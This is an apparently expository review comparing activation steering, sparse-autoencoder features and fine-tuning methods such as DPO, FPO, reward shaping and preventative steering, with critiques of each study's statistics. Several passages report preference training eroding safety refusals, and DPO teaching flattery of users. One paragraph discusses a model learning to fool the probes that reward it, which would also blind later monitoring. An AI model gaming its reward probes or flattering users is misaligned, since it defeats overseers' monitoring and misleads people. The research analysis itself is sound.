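| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

The probabilities show the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs. The drop in the first row is harmless because the model still agrees. The drops in the other rows are not harmless, because some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning. The two words in each of those pairs had similar meanings.

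Similarity is a problem because of the model's last step, which multiplies the final activation by a vector for each token to get that token's score. Suppose the vectors have one entry for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, 2) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves the activation along the difference between their vectors, (0, −1). The negation that the two words share cancels out, so training only makes the model less emphatic. This lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 2, which widens the gap as intended. But the score of "Yes" doesn't change, so "Yes" gains on both.

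For whole responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

Here S_w is the sum of the model's final activations as it processes the chosen response, and S_l is the same sum for the rejected one. Training on a pair with a high score is likely to reduce the probability of its chosen response.

The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because the training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

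Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. A developer can therefore avoid the problem, but needs to check more than whether each label is correct. For example, "I can't help with that" may well be slightly better than "I won't help with that", but training on the pair could still do harm.

### Putting steering and training on one scale

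Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to compare the side effects of steering and training directly. They start from a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. After an intervention, its output becomes

(W + m ΔW)h + (b + m Δb)

where m is the strength. Ordinary fine-tuning of the layer changes both W and b. LoRA sets ΔW to BA and leaves b alone. A steering vector leaves W alone and changes only b. Multiplying a trained change by m lets the researchers turn fine-tuning up and down in the same way as steering.

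For each prompt, they take two answers, one that expresses the target concept, A₊, and one that expresses its opposite, A₋. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review, these could be a favourable and an unfavourable review. They then compute

preference = log[P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log[(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Preference measures how much more likely the model is to write the target review than the other one. Utility measures the total probability it gives the two reviews, assuming both are sensible responses. If the target has a probability of 0.06 and the other review 0.02, preference is 1.10 and utility is −2.44. If stronger steering lowers these probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.20, but utility falls to −4.60 because the model has become less likely to write either review.

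In tests of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts, preference and utility changed with intervention strength in similar ways for fine-tuned weights, LoRA and steering vectors. Preference rose almost linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the intervention grew stronger in either direction.

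Xu and colleagues explain this with the idea that a model's normal activations occupy a small region of all the possible ones. A small push stays near that region, while a large one produces activations that the later layers never learned to handle. For positive m, they describe the decline with

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₊)²/L]⁻ᵖ

where m₊ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the normal region, and L and p control how fast D falls. Negative strengths have their own three constants. Preference then follows (αm + β)D(m) + c, and utility follows β′D(m) + c′, with the remaining letters fitted to the data.

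For example, let m₊ = 0, L = 100, p = 0.5, α = 1 and β = c = 0. At a strength of 10, D is 0.71 and preference is 7.1. At 30, D is 0.32 and preference is 9.5. At 100, D is 0.10 and preference is 9.95. Raising the strength from 30 to 100 adds only 0.45 to preference but cuts D by about two thirds, which also removes much of the utility.

The formulas fitted most of the curves closely, with R² above 0.95. This is good evidence for the curves' shapes but weaker evidence for the explanation for them, because the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and could fit many smooth curves.

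Utility in this sense also doesn't measure general ability. A model might give less probability to both reviews because it gives more to a different, equally good one. The study did not report scores on tests such as MMLU or GSM8K, so its results don't show whether steering or LoRA preserves more knowledge or reasoning.

None of the steering vectors came from an SAE. They were difference-in-means vectors, vectors trained to imitate examples and vectors trained with RePS. Adding an SAE feature's direction would fit the framework as a change to b, but its curve might fall sooner, since SAE training doesn't select directions for their effect on the output. Fixing a feature's level is slightly different. While the feature is active, its level is w · x + b, so the edit changes the activation x to

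x − (w · x)d + (α − b)d

where α is here the chosen level and d the feature's direction. The middle term depends on x in the same way as a rank-1 LoRA update, so this kind of SAE steering combines a small weight change with a constant vector.

### A loss that protects utility

To delay the fall in utility, Xu and colleagues propose a training loss called SPLIT:

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

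L₊ and L₋ are the SFT losses on the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term pushes the model to favour the target answer until its lead reaches θ. The other symbols are weights the developer chooses.

The table gives overall AxBench scores, out of 2.

| Model | Form of the change | Imitation | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Layer weights | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
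| | LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| | Steering vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Layer weights | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| | LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| | Steering vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

The paper describes SPLIT as consistently better, but on Gemma, RePS scored slightly higher for layer weights and LoRA. The test used eight prompts for each of ten concepts, so these differences may be noise. With SPLIT, all three forms of change scored almost the same on Gemma, so the training loss seems to have mattered more than whether the change was made to weights or activations. A difference-in-means vector, which involves no training loss, scored only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen.

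### Why the numbers can't simply be ranked

Losses reported in different studies are hard to compare. Steering a refusal feature lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by 33 points, and SFT lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average across several tests by 38.5 points. The steering result comes from a smaller model, a very strong edit and a single multiple-choice test. The SFT result comes from a different target and an average that includes written answers, and Joshi and colleagues made that loss almost disappear by changing the training settings.

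Scores reported under the same benchmark name can differ widely between studies. LoRA trained on examples scored 0.59 on Gemma 2 9B in the original AxBench study and 1.52 in *Why Steering Works*. The later study used ten concepts instead of hundreds, different test prompts and a newer judge. Its unsteered model scored 0.50, so a LoRA score of 0.59 in that study would have been only a slight improvement.

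Changing only the model can also reverse a ranking of steering methods. Siu and colleagues divided each method's success by its side effects. For reducing bias, a method called linear artificial tomography had the best ratio of the five on Gemma 2 2B (7.05) and Qwen 2.5 7B (8.70) but the worst on Llama 3.1 8B (1.40). The ratio also doesn't show how strong the change is, because a weak edit with tiny side effects can have the same ratio as a strong one that does serious damage.

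### Capability lost at equal success

A fair test would compare how much general ability each method costs when all of them succeed equally well on the target. If C₀ is the original model's general score, the cost of a method at success level s is

C₀ − (the best general score among its settings that reach at least s)

To compare the side effects, researchers would take one model and one target and run each method across a range of settings. They would vary the features and strength for SAE steering, the learning rate and data for SFT, those two plus β for DPO and RLHF, and the wording for prompting. They would choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. The general tests would need to include written maths, jailbreaks and social behaviour such as sycophancy, as well as MMLU.

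Shenfeld and colleagues came close to this by comparing the best trade-offs of SFT and GRPO across many settings. None of the studies described so far has done it for SAE features, SFT, DPO and RLHF together.

Researchers would also have to report results at several success levels, because the answer can depend on the level. Joshi and colleagues show this by fixing the permitted loss of general ability instead and comparing the gains. On the bar exam questions, with a limit of 2 points lost, SFT gained 7.3 points and SDFT 8.6. With a limit of 3 points, SFT still gained 7.3, but SDFT gained 18.5. A developer who needed only a small improvement could have used either method, but one who needed 15 points would have lost much more general ability with SFT.

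## Can steering and training be used together?

A developer can use a model's features to influence what it learns in training, or train the model first and steer it afterwards. Several experiments with the first approach had large effects, though many of them used ordinary steering vectors or small classifiers instead of SAE features. In the one direct test of SAE steering on a fine-tuned model, steering raised the MMLU score by only 0.4 percentage points.

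### Limiting how far features move

DPO compares a model with its reference model only through the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Token-level DPO (TDPO) is stricter, because it also compares the probabilities of every possible next token at every position. For a response of 1,024 tokens from Gemma 2, that means about 262 million probabilities. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) introduces feature-level constrained preference optimisation (FPO). FPO compares SAE features instead, because only a few dozen of the 16,000 in its dictionary are active at a time.

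FPO's loss for a preference pair is −log σ(u), with

u = (β/n_w) log π(y_w|q) − (β/n_l) log π(y_l|q) − γ_ref − δ

The first two terms come from SimPO, where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. SimPO then subtracts the same constant for every pair. FPO instead subtracts γ_ref, which is the value of the first two terms under the reference model. The last term is the feature penalty:

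δ = α[βD(y_l) − βD(y_w)]

D(y) measures how far the features have moved on response y. The program averages each feature's level over the response in each model, sums the squared differences between these averages for the features that are strongest in either model, and divides by a fixed number k. Suppose k is 2 and the same two features are strongest in both models. If one has risen from 3 to 5 and the other has stayed at 2, D is (2² + 0²)/2 = 2.

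The optimiser treats D(y_w), the term for the chosen response, as a constant. It can therefore lower the loss by keeping features near their old levels on the rejected response, but not by doing so on the chosen one. The developer no longer needs the SAE after training.

Yin and colleagues computed the reference model's outputs and feature levels in advance, much as developers can for DPO, so the reference model took up no GPU memory during training. FPO used about 17.6% less memory than TDPO-2, the stronger version of TDPO, and about as much as SimPO. Precomputing saves memory but not total computation, because the reference model and the SAE must still process the whole dataset once.

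The researchers started with Gemma 2 models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and trained them on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred FPO's responses, so 50 is a tie. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

| FPO compared with | 2B: AlpacaEval 2 | 2B: Arena-Hard | 9B: AlpacaEval 2 | 9B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
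| SFT only | 54.7 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| SimPO | 51.1 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| TDPO-2 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.5 |

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of more than 5 points over state-of-the-art baselines, but the only result that large is FPO's 55.1% win rate, before length correction, against the SFT model, which had no preference training. With 805 questions, the win rate between two equally good models would typically differ from 50% by about 1.8 points through chance alone, and FPO's leads over DPO are all smaller than that. FPO also beat the SFT model only narrowly, so preference training may have had too little effect in these runs to reveal differences between the methods.

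A second set of experiments penalised changes only in features related to one subject. With the penalty on French features, the model answered in French 3% of the time instead of 80%, while German and Italian were less affected. A penalty on features for harmful content reduced the success rate of attacks from 30% to 5%, while a penalty on safety features raised it to 80%. The main text doesn't give the same rates for the model before preference training, so it's unclear whether the penalty stopped the model from learning something new or suppressed something it already did.

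### Taking a concept out of the reward

FPO penalizes changes in features whether or not the developer wants them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding what a preference dataset rewards, so that the developer can then decide what the model should not learn from it.

Researchers ran an SAE over Dolci, a public preference dataset from the team behind Olmo, and grouped features that tend to fire together. They then measured which groups were more common in chosen than in rejected responses. These differences predicted how Llama 3.1 8B's responses would change after DPO, with an R² of 0.9. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58.

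The analysis also found pairs that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. DPO on Dolci did make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, so the features had identified a real problem in the data.

To keep a model from learning such a behaviour, Bhalla and colleagues tried several methods, including one called reward shaping. Let s(y) be a score for how strongly response y shows the unwanted concept, such as the level of an SAE feature for bold text. Reward shaping replaces the reward r(q, y) with

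r(q, y) − λs(y)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Putting this reward through DPO's derivation gives the loss

−log σ(m + λ[s(y_w) − s(y_l)])

where m is DPO's usual margin. Suppose that training has just begun, so m is 0, and that λ is 1. Under ordinary DPO, every pair would have a weight of 0.5. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher for bold text, the pair's weight falls to 0.12, because the bold text already accounts for much of the preference. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the weight rises to 0.88. The model then learns mostly from pairs in which the plainer response won.

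Formatting is a good test because a text search can count it without a judge model. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind at a time (bold text, emojis, em dashes, tables or horizontal lines) and also counted the others. Most methods reduced formatting in general, not just the targeted kind. In both reward shaping and data filtering, using SAE features kept the change closer to the targeted kind but also removed less of it.

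Feature splitting could explain both results. If an SAE has one feature for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX, a correction based on the first won't affect tables, but it will miss bold text in LaTeX.

Reward shaping also worked best for restoring refusals, in tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of the general improvement from DPO. A difference-in-means vector or a trained classifier can supply the score instead of an SAE.

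Narrower behaviours were harder to remove. DPO had made Llama more likely to write questionable fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions, invent links to support services and flatter users who proposed speculative physics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers think these behaviours are too closely tied to others in the data to be removed separately. If flattery about physics is partly a general tendency to flatter, correcting the physics examples leaves that tendency in place.

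### Rewards from a model's own activations

The score can also serve as the main reward. Goodfire, whose steering service is now deprecated, took this approach in Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), *Features as Rewards*. Their "features" are the readings of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, and not entries in an SAE's dictionary. They used the probes to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, in three steps:

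1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Reinforcement learning trains the model to score well, with the model's original version also checking that the text is readable and on topic.

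Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training examples, using web search to check facts. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps then cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check every response instead would have cost about $344,000.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but training alone accounts for only 10 of those 58 percentage points. Another 13 came from correcting or retracting flagged claims, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, which seems to have made the model more careful in the rest of its answer. With the same monitoring and its own corrections left in the text, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking answers as the model wrote them, which a developer could do without reinforcement learning.

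Side effects were small. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, down from 63.6), so it hadn't become vaguer.

A model rewarded for satisfying a probe might learn to fool it, which would also make the probe useless for monitoring the model later. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn a reward just by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misled the frozen copy, but Gemini judged that its rate of successful corrections rose during training. Because Gemini had also labeled the probes' training data, this check could miss mistakes that Gemini makes consistently.

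### Steering during fine-tuning

Preventative steering adds a persona vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning, then removes it afterward. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program introduced persona vectors in 2025. They are difference-in-means directions for traits such as sycophancy, not SAE features.

Adding the trait through steering during training reduces how much of it the weights need to supply. Suppose that fitting the training examples requires a level of 4 along the trait's direction and the model starts at 0. Without steering, training would change the weights until they supplied all 4. If steering adds 3 during training, the weights have to supply only 1, and the model keeps only that 1 when steering stops. If steering adds 5, the weights have to supply −1, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. Inoculation works in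 much the same way, but uses an instruction in the prompt instead of a vector.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), two of the researchers tested the method on new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 different conversations. For the model, a true fact that was absent from its earlier training is much like an invented one, so this fine-tuning can also teach it to make up facts.

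Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more. Chen and Arditi then set each kind of steering to the strength that returned hallucination to its original level. With preventative steering, the model still got 79% of the new facts right. Steering the finished model away from hallucination instead reduced accuracy to 37% and substantially lowered its MMLU score.

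This is a fairer comparison than most, because both methods had to achieve the same reduction in hallucination. It shows that steering a model strongly enough after fine-tuning can undo much of what the model has just learned. Preventative steering also lowered accuracy by 14 points on the facts the training was meant to teach. The results come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data that didn't teach the unwanted traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, and MMLU scores barely changed. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that these refusals can change a great deal.

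They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination. The table compares training without steering to training with the strongest steering they tried. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench safety test that the model complied with.

| Model | Attack success: no steering | Attack success: steering | Hallucination: steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
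| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals much more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, and it may partly have reversed a weakening of refusals caused by training on the hallucination data. That training probably did weaken them, since attack success was only 8% to 48% when Tang and colleagues trained the same models on sycophancy data.

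The effect was smaller and less predictable when the target was sycophancy. The success rate of attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but its results on a second safety test improved slightly. All three models improved on at least one safety test and got worse on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

Preventative steering also suppressed hallucination much less in Tang and colleagues' test than in Chen and Arditi's. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Tang and colleagues also trained on examples meant to teach hallucination, whereas Chen and Arditi trained on new facts, which encouraged it only as a side effect.

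### Steering a model that has already been fine-tuned

In principle, steering could improve a fine-tuned model further by adjusting its activations at each token. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to make these adjustments. At each token, the network reads the activation at one layer, picks one SAE feature and adds that feature's direction at a fixed strength. They trained the network with PPO, rewarding it when the language model's final answer was correct, and left the language model's weights unchanged.

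Adaptive feature masking restricts the network to selecting from a small starting set of features and those that have already fired in the current response. This stops it from selecting the same few features every time.

On Gemma 2 2B without fine-tuning, the method raised MMLU accuracy from 52.1% to 55.4%. Most of the gain came from answer formatting rather than knowledge. The unsteered model sometimes answered with an asterisk or a blank space instead of A, B, C or D, and steering made it choose a letter. In a separate run, restricting the model's output to those four letters alone raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%. Steering reached 55.55%, only 0.36 points higher.

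Cho and colleagues also report 55.2% for the original model, 55.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and 56.1% with steering added to fine-tuning. They describe the gains as additive. The 55.2% matches the score with answers restricted to the four letters, which suggests that all three scores were measured under that restriction. If so, better formatting can't explain the 0.4 points gained by adding steering.

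Chance could still explain steering's 0.4-point gain on MMLU, which is about 56 questions on the full test set of about 14,000. The uncertainty depends on how many answers steering changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If it changed 5% of all answers in these ways, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.19 points, and the gain would be just large enough to be statistically significant. If it changed 10%, the standard error would be about 0.27 points, too large for the gain to be significant.

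Results also vary from one training run to the next. Without fine-tuning, the standard deviation of MMLU scores over three runs was 0.16 points for the steered model and 0.23 for the unsteered model. The paper doesn't report standard deviations for the fine-tuned models. A gain of 0.4 points is therefore weak evidence that steering adds anything to fine-tuning, and the evidence for the 0.5-point gain from fine-tuning itself is hardly stronger. Even if both gains are real, a different learning rate might have improved the fine-tuned model as much as steering did.

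The larger gains in the paper come from models without fine-tuning, and some of those are also doubtful. On HarmBench, refusals rose from 41.5% to 49.1%, but the classifier that judged the refusals had also supplied the reward during training. Always steering with the most active feature gave 48.0%, so learning which feature to pick added little. The strongest evidence for the learned network comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. On its ambiguous questions, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 65.9%, while steering with random features or the most active ones didn't help.

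A network trained for one task can also reduce performance on another. When Cho and colleagues used the MMLU network on maths problems, accuracy was 10.3 points lower than without steering. A developer would have to train a network for each task and know when to switch it on, which removes much of the convenience that made steering attractive. For Gemma, training each network took between half an hour and five and a half hours on one A100 GPU.

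### Using steering to examine a trained model

Cho and colleagues value their method more for studying models than for improving scores. Because the network steers with one feature at a time, they can look for cases where the same text led to a right answer with one feature and a wrong answer with another.

In one maths problem, steering with a feature labelled as emotional relationships led the model to correctly multiply 3 miles per hour by 2, while steering with a feature labelled as claims and benefits led it to divide by 2. Neither label is obviously related to speed, which is another sign that labels are a poor guide to what steering will do.

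Steering can also test an explanation of a model's behaviour. If a feature drives a behaviour, turning the feature down should make the behaviour less common, as with the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. A developer could run a similar test before releasing a model. The studies of combined methods described here used open models in research settings. They don't show how often developers combine steering with training, or whether any product relies on SAE steering.

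Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering on the chosen responses during DPO, but this didn't work well. To find out why, they took the refusal vector from the model before DPO and applied it at increasing strengths to models trained in different ways. It had less effect on the model they had steered during training. A new refusal vector computed from that model was also weaker than normal, though the difference was smaller.

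They suspect that the model became less sensitive to the steering direction because this helped it fit the data. Training on Dolci was making the model refuse less, while the steering was meant to make it refuse more. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses instead worked better and left the vector more effective. Reward shaping may avoid the problem because it changes the loss without forcing the model's activations in any particular direction. A developer who plans to steer a model after training it therefore needs to retest any vector or feature that worked before training.
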